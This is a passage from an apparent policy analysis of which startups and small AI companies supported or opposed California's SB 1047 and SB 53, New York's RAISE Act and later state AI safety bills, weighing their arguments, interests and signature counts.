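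The remaining names come from the committee lists, which in April had 38 supporters besides the three sponsors. Most were nonprofits, student groups and campaign organisations. About nine seem to have been companies that built AI, sold it or made hardware for it. These were Imbue, the three smaller firms in the table, AE Studio, Causative Labs, Fathom Radiant, General Agents and "Loveable Labs Incorporated." The last is probably Lovable, a Swedish company whose legal name differs by one letter and whose software builds apps from written descriptions. Lovable was tiny in early 2024 and became one of Europe's fastest-growing startups the following year.

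Y Combinator opposed the bill, but at least one company it had funded, Depict.ai, supported it. Three investment firms, Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Higher Ground Labs, also registered support, though all are much smaller than Andreessen Horowitz. Elicit's chief executive went on to back SB 53 in 2025, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

### Notion's argument from dependence

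Last's letter contains an argument that applies to any company building on models it did not train. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. A company that builds on someone else's model cannot make that model safe.
2. Unless the law gives duties to the model's developer, the job of preventing severe harm falls on the companies that build on it.
3. A disaster involving one AI product would damage trust in all of them and provoke much harsher rules.
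4. Duties on the largest developers would make such a disaster less likely and cost startups little or nothing.

If all four arguments are correct, startups gain from a bill like SB 1047 even though it does not mention them, but some of the arguments are more convincing than others.

Notion was right that it could not make a model safe, at least against the harms covered by the bill. An application company can filter requests, limit what its product does and watch for abuse, but it cannot inspect the training data, change the underlying model or test it with the safeguards off. If Notion blocked someone looking for help with a pathogen, that person could try another product built on the same model, whereas a safeguard in the model itself would cover every product that uses it.

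Opponents thought the law should target people who misuse models. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental flaw, which no amendment had fixed, was that it regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. Notion replied that using AI to commit crimes is already illegal, and that relying on this is like dropping background checks on gun buyers because murder is illegal. The comparison is slightly off, since a background check screens the buyer and SB 1047 regulated the maker. Still, the threat of punishment does little to stop someone who expects to die or escape, and nobody can compensate for the damage from a mass-casualty attack.

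The objection is much stronger for everyday harms. A biased hiring tool or a careless medical chatbot does damage largely because of how a company chose to use a model, and that company can often fix it. Newsom complained in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Regulating on that basis is reasonable for hiring tools, but it would not help much with a general-purpose chatbot that can explain how to culture a virus, because nothing about the chatbot's setting looks risky until someone asks.

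The weakest part of Notion's letter is its claim about where the burden would fall. Last wrote that making application developers solely responsible for the safety of systems they hadn't built would be "unrealistic and crippling." That may well be true, but the veto of SB 1047 did not make them solely responsible. Victims could still sue a model's developer, and the large labs' voluntary promises to test their models remained in place. Notion was comparing the bill with a system of rules on applications that California had not adopted.

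Such rules were a real possibility, though. In the same session, the legislature was considering AB 2930, a bill on automated decision tools. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, companies using those tools would have had to assess their impact every year, notify the people affected and give the state the assessments within seven days of a request. An application company could reasonably fear that lawmakers who decided against regulating models would regulate products instead. But AB 2930 was about discrimination, and passing SB 1047 would have done nothing to stop it, so a startup could easily have ended up with both laws. Notion therefore had a good reason to prefer that duties concerning catastrophes fall on developers rather than application companies, but little reason to expect that regulating developers would spare it from regulation.

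The argument about trust had support from outside the industry. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told legislators in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that AI companies need public confidence to succeed, that this confidence was falling, and that basic safety checks would restore some of it. Notion argued that an early, moderate law could prevent what it called "knee-jerk overregulation" after an accident.

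How much that is worth to a startup depends on how far the bill would have reduced the risk, which nobody measured. A rough calculation suggests that a small reduction could be enough. Suppose a startup worth $20 million would lose half its value if an AI disaster scared off customers and brought in harsh rules. If the bill raised its yearly spending on models by $2,000, as in the earlier example where a supplier passed on all its compliance costs, the startup would break even if the bill cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. If the bill also created a 1% chance each year of losing a model the startup relies on, at a cost of $500,000, the break-even reduction would rise to 0.07 percentage points. Notion and its opponents disagree mostly about how large the yearly risk is. Someone who thinks it is around 1% could easily expect the bill to achieve either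 reduction, but if it is one in a million, the entire risk is smaller than the reduction needed.

Another difficulty is that the accident that ruins the industry's reputation might come from a small model the law does not cover. The trade associations and Newsom raised the same objection to the threshold. Last answered part of it by pointing out that computing power had been a good predictor of what models can do. He was right about the trend, but customers frightened by a disaster won't care how much computing power was used to train the model.

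The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though not a catastrophe, is a small test of Notion's prediction that incidents lead to tougher rules. About three months later, New York legislators introduced the stricter RAISE Act 2.0. This fits the prediction, although those legislators had wanted stronger rules since 2025 and the bill targeted model developers rather than companies like Notion. California's SB 53, a moderate law, was already in force and prevented neither the break-in nor the tougher proposal. SB 1047's testing and shutdown duties might have done more than SB 53's disclosure rules, but that is a guess.

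Notion wrote that it would face no new burdens and was "not concerned about indirect effects" from rules on its suppliers. It was right about the burdens. Its lack of concern about indirect effects was a judgement about its own position, which was safer than a tiny firm's because Notion is a large customer and buys closed models from more than one supplier. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, argued that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more reliant on proprietary ones. Last correctly replied that the bill would not ban open models or require developers to shut down copies outside their control, but he did not address the risk that large companies would release fewer open models. That risk mattered more to a startup running its whole product on free weights than to Notion.

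A narrower version of Last's argument still holds and is useful. Application companies cannot prevent catastrophic misuse on their own and would suffer if it happened, so they have an interest in someone else preventing it, as long as the rules don't cut off their supply of models. The letter does not establish that SB 1047 struck the right balance for every startup.

### Labs that might have had to comply

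Imbue's support is more interesting evidence than Notion's because the bill could have cost Imbue money. Imbue said in 2023 that it had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the earlier figures, it could have crossed SB 1047's threshold only by using the whole cluster to train a single model for more than nine months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their letter that the cost of training a covered model was "out of reach for all but the largest startups," and Imbue and Magic were among those largest startups.

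The text that Imbue backed in April was also stricter for young labs than the final one. It had no $100 million floor and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The second test would have covered cheaper models each year as training methods improved. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, it would have covered a lab spending about $17 million on computing in 2028. The lab's officers would also have had to certify the model's safety to the state under penalty of perjury.

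The committee's list does not explain why Imbue accepted this, but Imbue's 2023 comment to a federal agency, *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC*, gives a good idea of its thinking. Imbue wrote that developers should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. It wanted outside evaluators to have access to the systems themselves and governments to be able to shut down systems that break the rules. It had little faith in fines that a company can treat as a cost of doing business, or in disclosure rules without consequences. Most of this is close to what SB 1047 proposed in the spring of 2024.

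Imbue's policy positions did not fully match SB 1047. It opposed a new federal agency for AI, at least at that stage, because it would raise compliance costs and risk falling under the industry's influence. It opposed licensing because new entrants would find it hardest to get a licence. SB 1047 did not require licences, but until August it included a small state office, the Frontier Model Division. Imbue also wanted regulators to prioritise harms that people were already suffering, such as bias, which SB 1047 did not address. It evidently decided that a bill with real enforcement was worth having anyway, or that a small state office was less of a problem than a federal agency.

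Imbue shared the opponents' main economic worry, warning in 2023 that onerous regulation would mostly strengthen the companies that were already ahead. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, made almost the same argument against SB 1047, saying the bill would favour the biggest existing models and lead to fewer new ones. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected the idea that the bill would create exorbitant costs for startups that wanted to train large models. But it didn't estimate those costs, so a lab in Imbue's position had to judge them for itself.

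Magic's safety policy is the best clue to why it supported SB 1047. In 2024, Magic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, once they did well enough on coding benchmarks. Few companies of its size had published anything similar. A lab that already plans to pay for such tests loses less from a law that requires them, and it gains something if richer competitors can no longer skip them. This would be a sensible reason for Magic to support the bill, but it is inferred from the policy, not from anything Magic said about the bill.

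Magic supported the bill even though it was the sort of young, heavily funded lab that Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would burden.

### What the supporters stood to gain

Nearly everyone in this debate, including the bill's supporters, had something at stake. Notion has bought models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the bill put the work and expense of safety on such suppliers. That is a likely motive for Notion's support, which Last wrote it gave "as a company relying on these models." A wish to do a supplier a favour seems less likely, because OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic came round to it, cautiously, only five days after Notion's letter.

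Notion would not have had to comply with SB 1047, so its letter is little evidence of whether application companies would accept safety duties of their own. Opposition from other application companies is little evidence either, because they would not have had to comply with the bill. Imbue and Magic took a bigger risk, although a distant one. They may also have gained from their support, since a reputation for taking safety seriously helps a young lab hire researchers who care about it.

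The spring versions of the bill would also have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices, and would have banned unlawful discrimination between customers. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing power and the large models that startups need, and could give better deals to businesses they owned. CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, was also meant to help startups. A startup could support the bill for these commercial reasons without holding any view about catastrophes, but Notion mentioned neither the pricing rules nor CalCompute.

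Ties to AI safety funders are easier to find among the smaller supporters. Elicit grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that had received grants from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill. Gladstone AI sold advice on the risks the bill addressed. Critics also said the bill would benefit an AI company in which Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, held shares. He gave away his shares, which were worth about $20 million.

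Personal connections matter at least as much as money here. Simon Last signed Notion's letter and had invested in Imbue, so the two companies did not reach their conclusions entirely independently. Lovable's cofounder Anton Osika had worked at Depict.ai, which may explain how two Swedish startups appeared on a Californian committee's list. A dozen companies that know each other or share funders are much weaker evidence of what startups in general think than a dozen picked at random.

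Last's investments don't make Notion's argument wrong. Anyone can read SB 1047 to see whether it would have given Notion any duties, and whether a note-taking company can retrain its supplier's model depends on how the software works. The investments do matter for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as Notion's lack of concern about indirect effects. They are also a reason to look for what Last left out, which was the risk that large companies would stop releasing open models.

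The bill's opponents also had commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz had AI investments to protect, and Meta, which helped found the AI Alliance, had built its AI strategy on releasing open weights. Their warning about open models was still one of the best arguments against the bill. Notion, which supported the bill, had a commercial reason to assess it carefully, because it would have paid higher prices if it had misjudged the effect on its suppliers.

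## Founders and small companies behind SB 53, the RAISE Act and later state bills

Seven small companies and a few well-known founders backed SB 53 in 2025, and no startup or venture capital firm registered against it. None of the seven trained models big enough for the law to cover, but they wanted the companies that did to publish what they knew about the risks. The legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act said that local startups and venture firms supported his bill too, but he didn't name them. It is hard to find any small company that took a side on the 2026 bills under its own name.

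### The founders who spoke for SB 53

Andreas Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, whose software helps researchers analyse scientific papers. In July 2025 he said in a press release from Encode (2025), a co-sponsor of SB 53, that this work had taught him how much people need transparency from AI systems they use for critical decisions. He expected clear standards to speed up responsible innovation. In September, when the bill was waiting for Governor Newsom's signature, he said in *What They Are Saying*, a release from Senator Wiener's office, that it would "help give us all the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions." "All" overstates this, since the bill let companies decide much of what they would disclose.

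Darius Emrani, a former autonomous vehicle engineer, runs Scorecard, a platform for companies that build AI agents. In the same release, he called self-driving cars the first AI agents, said that transparency had made that industry safer, and thought the same approach would help companies deploy today's agents safely.

Steve Newman has co-founded eight startups, including Writely, which became Google Docs. By 2025 he was running a nonprofit, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, so he spoke as an experienced founder rather than for a company with something to lose. He claimed less than the other two, saying in July that reasonable people could disagree about much of AI policy, but that reporting requirements and whistleblower protections would inform the public without interfering with innovation.

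Sponsors of the bill put out both releases and chose whom to quote. The statements are good evidence of what these three founders thought, but they don't show how many others the sponsors asked.

### Geoff Ralston and Y Combinator

Geoff Ralston, president of Y Combinator until the end of 2022, endorsed SB 53. In *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* (Zeff, 2025), he said that Congress should be demanding transparency from frontier developers but was doing nothing serious, so states had to step up. He called the bill "a thoughtful, well-structured example of state leadership." Ralston had a commercial interest in the subject, having started a fund that invests in AI safety startups earlier in 2025, but he also knew the concerns of very young companies well from running Y Combinator.

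Ralston was not speaking for Y Combinator. A year before, the accelerator had organised startups against SB 1047 with an open letter warning of harm to open-source AI and to competition (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, 2024). It registered no position on SB 53 with the Assembly committee. The closest thing to one is a statement from the American Innovators Network, a startup lobbying group that launched with Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz among its partners. In *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the network's executive director, Vanessa Day, said it shared the bill's aim of more transparency but objected to regulating AI "at the model level" because that could lead to fifty different state regimes and hurt small companies. This is only indirect evidence of what Y Combinator's leaders thought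 of the bill, since a partner need not agree with every statement the group makes.

Ralston and Day agreed that Congress should set the rules but disagreed about what states should do in the meantime. The network had already asked senators for a temporary pause on state AI regulation, according to *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium 99 to 1 in early July, days before Ralston's endorsement appeared.

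Day's worry about fifty different state regimes is reasonable for a lab that trains frontier models, but it is harder to apply to most of the companies she was speaking for. A company that only builds applications has no duties under SB 53, and it would still have none if every other state copied the law word for word. Her argument applies to these companies only if some states would write broader laws.

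### Seven companies among the registered supporters

For its hearing on 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 56 supporters of SB 53, or 54 if Encode, which appears under three names, counts once. Most were nonprofits, unions, and groups concerned with children or privacy. Redwood Research, Apart Research and Nonlinear may sound like startups but are nonprofits. Anthropic was the only frontier developer. That leaves seven small businesses:

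| Company | Signatory of the August letter | Business | Place in the AI market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depict.ai | Oliver Edholm | Product displays for online shops | Application company |
| EarningsStream | Connor Flexman | Financial data, to judge by its name | Unclear |
| Elicit | Andreas Stuhlmüller | Research assistant for scientific papers | Application company |
| Eon Systems | Michael Andregg | Simulating brains in software | Research company, not a frontier lab |
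| Momentum | Nick Fitz | Donation software for charities | Mostly outside it |
| Scorecard | Darius Emrani | Testing tools for AI agents | Testing company |
| Trevi Digital Assets Fund | Jacob Eliosoff | Cryptocurrency investment | Outside it |

All seven had signed a joint letter of 7 August to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Encode published the letter, which had 34 signatories, including the bill's three sponsors. The committee's list mostly reflects the same recruiting effort, so it adds no independent evidence about these companies. A named person signed for each company, but only Stuhlmüller and Emrani gave their own reasons elsewhere.

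Depict.ai and Elicit had also backed SB 1047, and Michael Andregg of Eon Systems co-founded Fathom Radiant, a hardware company that supported it. Notion, Imbue and Magic, the three well-funded startups that backed SB 1047, are not among the supporters this time. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they turned against regulation. They may have thought a milder bill didn't need their help, or nobody may have asked them.

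Without Imbue and Magic, SB 53 had no registered supporter that was both small and plausibly on its way to training a frontier model. The August letter to legislators said the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies," which was true for all seven signatories. Their support shows that some small firms welcomed rules for the largest developers, but not whether a young lab would have accepted such rules for itself.

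The signatories endorsed a stricter version of the bill than the one Newsom signed. Their letter concerned the 17 July version, which still required outside audits from 2030 and let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, within limits meant to keep it to well-resourced companies at the frontier. Legislators removed both provisions about a month later. The signatories also liked the bill because it included CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. They argued that it would make computing more accessible to startups, but acknowledged that it depended on the state funding it.

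The sponsors made their last big appeal on 24 September, when Encode and 22 other groups wrote to Newsom asking the state not to repeat with AI the mistake it had made with social media. Nearly all the signatories worked on child safety, privacy or technology policy, and none was a startup or other small company.

### Who registered against SB 53

The committee listed nine opponents. The Business Software Association, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it.

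All nine are associations. No individual company, venture firm, accelerator or group dedicated to representing startups registered against the bill. This was a big change from 2024, but it doesn't prove that startups had no objections. Some of these associations have many small members, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the 5 September amendments.

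Venture firms were among the opponents of SB 53, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a September 2025 TechCrunch article. The article also described an argument from Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers that state AI bills in California and New York risked breaching constitutional limits on how states regulate interstate commerce. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry was complaining mainly in Wiener's office that year instead of in newspapers. The industry's complaints had also shifted from liability in 2024 to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

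In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations asked for the bill to state that a frontier developer's duties do not extend to a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. That might have reassured companies that release open-weight models, which many startups rely on. It could also have left nobody responsible for some modified models, because the company modifying them would rarely use 10^26 FLOP of its own.

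### How disclosure might help companies that build on models

Together, the founders' brief statements, the August letter and Anthropic's letter to the committee form an argument. It starts from the fact that the developer of a model knows far more about the model's dangers than the companies that buy access to it. Left to themselves, developers share this knowledge unevenly. Zeff noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, months before publishing a safety report on it, and that OpenAI had decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1.

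Competition could make this worse. Anthropic told the committee that without a law, labs would have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as their models became more powerful. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, made a similar point about companies that need to raise money or meet profit targets. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he described the law as a counterweight to the temptation to take shortcuts. A disclosure duty on every large developer gives startups better information about their suppliers and gives legislators evidence for targeting later rules more precisely.

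Emrani's comparison concerns the first of those two benefits, and California's experience with self-driving cars partly supports him. From 2014, companies testing these cars on the state's roads had to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, in public reports that named the company. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her. The department suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Mandatory reporting worked in that case because the regulator could check the company's account and take its cars off the road.

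SB 53 gives California no comparable power over a model. Its incident reports will also be much less useful to customers than the collision reports were. The state's summaries will be anonymous, so an agent builder choosing between two suppliers won't learn which one had the incident. Collisions are also common enough that anyone can compare companies' collision rates per mile, but catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for such comparisons.

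The agent builder can compare the safety documents that large developers publish. These are useful, but they are closer to a carmaker's description of its own safety programme than to a record of crashes. It is also hard to know how much of the improvement in self-driving cars came from disclosure and how much from better engineering.

Stuhlmüller's point about policy is stronger because it doesn't require each startup to read safety reports. Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

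Small companies have good reason to want this evidence, because legislators who don't know where the dangers are are more likely to write broad rules that cover firms that pose none. The evidence might persuade legislators to be stricter, but a startup that relies on a dangerous model would probably want to know it is dangerous.

### Whether the reports become a formality

The main objection is that companies could satisfy SB 53 with documents that tell outsiders very little. The law requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them, but the Assembly committee acknowledged that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Since a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a promise but not for promising little, its lawyers have a strong reason to keep the promises vague. Companies may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,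 public safety or national security, although they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years.

Nobody routinely checks compliance, either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quoted Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough." If ARI is right, a startup will get a well-written safety document from its supplier but have no way to tell whether the supplier follows it.

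The law's first year gives the objection some support. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. These groups were campaigning for binding federal standards, so they had an interest in finding transparency laws inadequate. But SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident partly supports their claim. Under it, a developer might never have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face was the sort of business that Emrani and Stuhlmüller expected to benefit from public evidence.

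Supporters can reply that a published promise has more force than a voluntary one, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. The developer can still weaken its safety work, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that published safety policies could also help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits, which might involve far more money than the law's own fines. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

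ARI has the stronger argument if we consider only California's law. A company's duty to follow its own plan is real, but someone outside the company needs to check that it does. The August signatories had endorsed such a check in the form of audits, which legislators later dropped, so the objection applies less to the bill they supported than to the final law. Stuhlmüller and Emrani praised the final text anyway. Ziosi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to SB 53, concede that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

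The better defence of SB 53 is that it was a first step, and Illinois took a second within a year with SB 315. Encode, which campaigned for SB 315, says it is the strongest such law in the country because of its third-party audits. The audits have not begun, so it is too early to know whether auditors will find anything the companies' own reports leave out.

### New York's unnamed supporters

In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said the RAISE Act had wide support, including from some venture capital firms and some New York startups. Transformer's article on the battle over the act also counted startups and investors among its supporters. Neither Bores nor the article named any of them. When Governor Hochul signed the act, the New York State Senate's release quoted only the act's two sponsors, and the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which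 had campaigned for the act all year, credited parents.

The claim that small New York companies backed the RAISE Act therefore rests largely on the word of its co-author, Bores. He may well be right, since he had worked at several technology companies, including startups, and knew people to ask. His bill would also have bound very few firms. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, put the number in the high single digits or perhaps low double digits. But without the supporters' names, nobody can check what they do, whether the bill would have affected them, or which version they had read.

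The version of the RAISE Act matters because Bores revised the bill repeatedly. He wrote a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comments, then did the same with a second draft in December. He published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June. The large developers' influence on the text is therefore on record and much easier to trace than any influence from startups.

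On 29 May 2025, about thirty investors on the other side, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures and John Borthwick of betaworks, signed a letter of concern about the bill, published in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). The American Innovators Network also campaigned against it, according to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The lack of named founders among the bill's supporters could be because New York founders who hoped to raise money from these firms kept their support private, or because few founders supported it.

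### Few small companies took sides in 2026

Small companies are even less visible in the debates of 2026. The AI companies that testified for Illinois's SB 315 were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the law binds both. Encode celebrates the law but does not mention any startup that helped pass it. New York legislators introduced RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October, so it has had little time to attract supporters of any size. Some small firms may have filed positions or written to their representatives unnoticed, but they do not seem to have played much part in either campaign.

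SB 315 would have been a good test of what small AI companies think, because testing firms stand to gain from its yearly audits, while application companies might end up paying for some of them. We would learn more from a letter signed by a few firms of each kind than from another joint statement about transparency.

Several things may explain the silence. By 2026 California had a law in force that gave most startups no duties, so a similar bill elsewhere was less alarming and less exciting. The argument about state laws had largely moved to Congress. Sponsors who could call OpenAI as a witness also had less need for small companies to testify.

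### Narrower bills or changed minds

The opposition changed far more than the support. Over 130 founders had signed a letter against SB 1047, and a San Francisco house for AI programmers threw a party to celebrate the veto, as TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* recalls. The same article found that, a year later, Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be at war with Wiener. Support from small companies was roughly as thin as before, and it no longer included the best-known names.

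Anthropic supported SB 1047 only cautiously but endorsed SB 53 outright. It told the committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and prominent critic of SB 1047, doubted that SB 53 would calm the public's worries about AI, but said it could still be worth doing.

Andreessen Horowitz softened its tone on SB 53. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said after the signing that the law had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups, according to Tech Policy Press. He still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought could squeeze startups out. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiener presented the shift from liability to transparency as a departure from his earlier bill.

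New York offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. In June 2025 the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) said that the RAISE Act and other bills would place heavy compliance burdens on businesses, especially startups. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported a later rewrite of the act. In December, after that rewrite and Hochul's signature, Tech:NYC called the act's alignment with California's law a positive step. The changed text is a much more likely explanation for this shift than a new view of catastrophic risk, because only six months had passed and the December statement was about consistency between states, not safety.

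A company that opposed SB 1047 and later supported a similarly demanding bill would be good evidence of changed minds, and OpenAI comes closest. It opposed SB 1047, which included yearly outside audits, and two years later testified for Illinois's SB 315, which also includes them. But *Regulating the Frontier* describes the Illinois law, like those of California and New York, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so OpenAI was still supporting a milder kind of law than the one it had opposed.

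No small company is known to have made even that partial switch. The small companies that had supported SB 1047 either also backed SB 53 or registered no position on it. Ralston had left Y Combinator well before it campaigned against SB 1047, so his endorsement of SB 53 is not a reversal of its position. Some founders who signed the 2024 letter may have changed their minds about catastrophic risk, but most had no duties under SB 53 and little reason to share their views on it.

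## Whether venture-led coalitions spoke for startups

The venture-led coalitions spoke for well over a hundred founders who signed their letters, and probably for others who agreed but did not sign. They had no good basis for saying that startups in general opposed these bills, because most startups never took a public position and the investors behind the coalitions had interests that many startups did not share.

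The investors did claim to speak for startups as a group. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote in *Why YC went to DC* (2024) that he had gone to Washington to "be the voice of little tech." A month later, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that it was time to stand up for little tech.

A coalition could speak for startups in three senses. Startups could have authorised it, by joining it or signing what it wrote. It could resemble them closely enough that its opinion is a fair guide to theirs. Or it could share their interests, so that the same laws help or hurt both. A coalition can speak for startups in one of these senses without doing so in the others, just as a union's lawyer has the members' authority but need not resemble them.

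### The letters of 2024

Y Combinator released its letter against SB 1047 on Friday 21 June 2024. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called it a "grassroots letter" that had come out of the founder community in less than 48 hours, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. The legislature had printed a new version of the bill the day before, so some founders probably signed before that version was available to read.

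Reports give different numbers of signatories. Politico counted more than 140 founders in June, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* counted more than 130 in August. Both can be true, since any number above 140 is also above 130. Some reports counted companies instead of people. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* gave over 140, and Silicon Republic roughly 140. If a few signatories cofounded the same company, there would be slightly fewer companies than founders, which might explain the lower figure. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

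The other groups had much less authority from startups to speak for them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener in its own name and said its insight came from working closely with founders. That insight may be real, but it is an investor's account of what founders think. Engine (2024) said it worked with "a community of thousands" of startups, but only its policy director in Washington signed its letter. Neither group reported asking startups to vote on a position.

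The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August. NVCA (2024) said it was writing on behalf of venture investors "and the entrepreneurs they support." Only NVCA's president signed the letter. A startup doesn't authorise NVCA to speak for it by taking money from an NVCA member.

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, was broader. Its more than 50 founding members and collaborators included universities, chipmakers and startups. It asked for a veto in the name of "members of the AI Alliance" without listing which ones agreed. Hugging Face was one of the original members, and its researcher Yacine Jernite had a more mixed view. He thought the bill misunderstood who trains large models, but said its aim of making developers more accountable was in line with Hugging Face's earlier positions (Goldman 2024,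 *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

Some of the letters were also less independent than they look. NVCA's letter repeats 25 consecutive words, about "severe unintended consequences," from a June letter by think tanks and others, reproduced in Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). NVCA also objected to a rule about "hazardous capability," but the July text that Andreessen Horowitz had quoted four days earlier used "critical harm." NVCA was apparently asking legislators to reject wording they had already replaced. When several groups work from the same draft, their letters shouldn't count as separate assessments of the bill.

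### The 228 names on the veto letter

After the bill passed, an online letter titled *Open Letter* asked Governor Newsom to veto it. Its list of signatories had 228 entries by mid-September. The letter's main sentence shares 26 consecutive words with the open letter Andreessen Horowitz published in June, and three signatories worked for the firm or its crypto arm.

The signatories gave their own job titles, which makes it possible to sort them:

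| Title given | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, cofounder or chief executive | 79 | 35% |
| Academic or student | 21 | 9% |
| Investor | 18 | 8% |
| Think tank, advocacy group or trade group | 14 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 96 | 42% |

The last group includes engineers at Meta, Nvidia and Google, other startup executives, and people who described themselves as retired or gave no employer. Some signatories had industry ties that their listed titles omit. Yann LeCun signed as a New York University professor but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Ion Stoica signed as a Berkeley professor but had also cofounded the AI company Databricks.

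Four people signed twice, and 16 of the 228 entries come from two companies, Kindo and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The 79 founder and chief executive entries come from 78 people at 74 organisations. A few of these are not startups, such as an investment firm and an open-source foundation, which leaves roughly 70 companies.

Seventy companies is still a substantial number, and several of the founders gave specific reasons. Two were worried about the supply of open-weight models. Yuriy Dybskiy of Puma.tech wrote that a small startup could compete with large companies only by using open models, and Cole Roberts of Tulip Trials, which applies AI to healthcare, said the company could not do its work without them. It would be wrong to describe the letter as coming from 228 founders or to dismiss it as the work of investors and professors.

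### What the signature counts can establish

NVCA counted over 4,200 California AI startups that had raised venture capital since 2020. If all 140 signatories of Y Combinator's letter came from different companies in that group, they would make up 3.3% of it. The three well-funded supporters, Notion, Imbue and Magic, would make up 0.07%. The other 4,057 companies, or 96.6%, would be on neither side's list.

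The share of companies opposed to the bill depended almost entirely on the views of those silent companies. It was 3.3% if they all supported the bill, leaving only the 140 signatories opposed, and 99.9% if they all opposed it, leaving only three in favor. Adding the roughly 70 companies from the veto letter would raise the minimum to 5% if none had also signed in June and all were Californian, though neither assumption is likely to be quite right.

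The denominator is also rough, because it leaves out startups that never raised venture capital, whose founders may see investors' politics differently, and includes companies that had since closed or grown large. A more accurate count would change the 3.3% a little but would not clarify the silent companies' views.

Since 140 is about 47 times three, it is tempting to conclude that nearly all startups with an opinion were against the bill. That would follow only if opponents and supporters were equally likely to speak up. If opponents were more likely to, each supporter on record stands for more silent ones, and the estimate falls:

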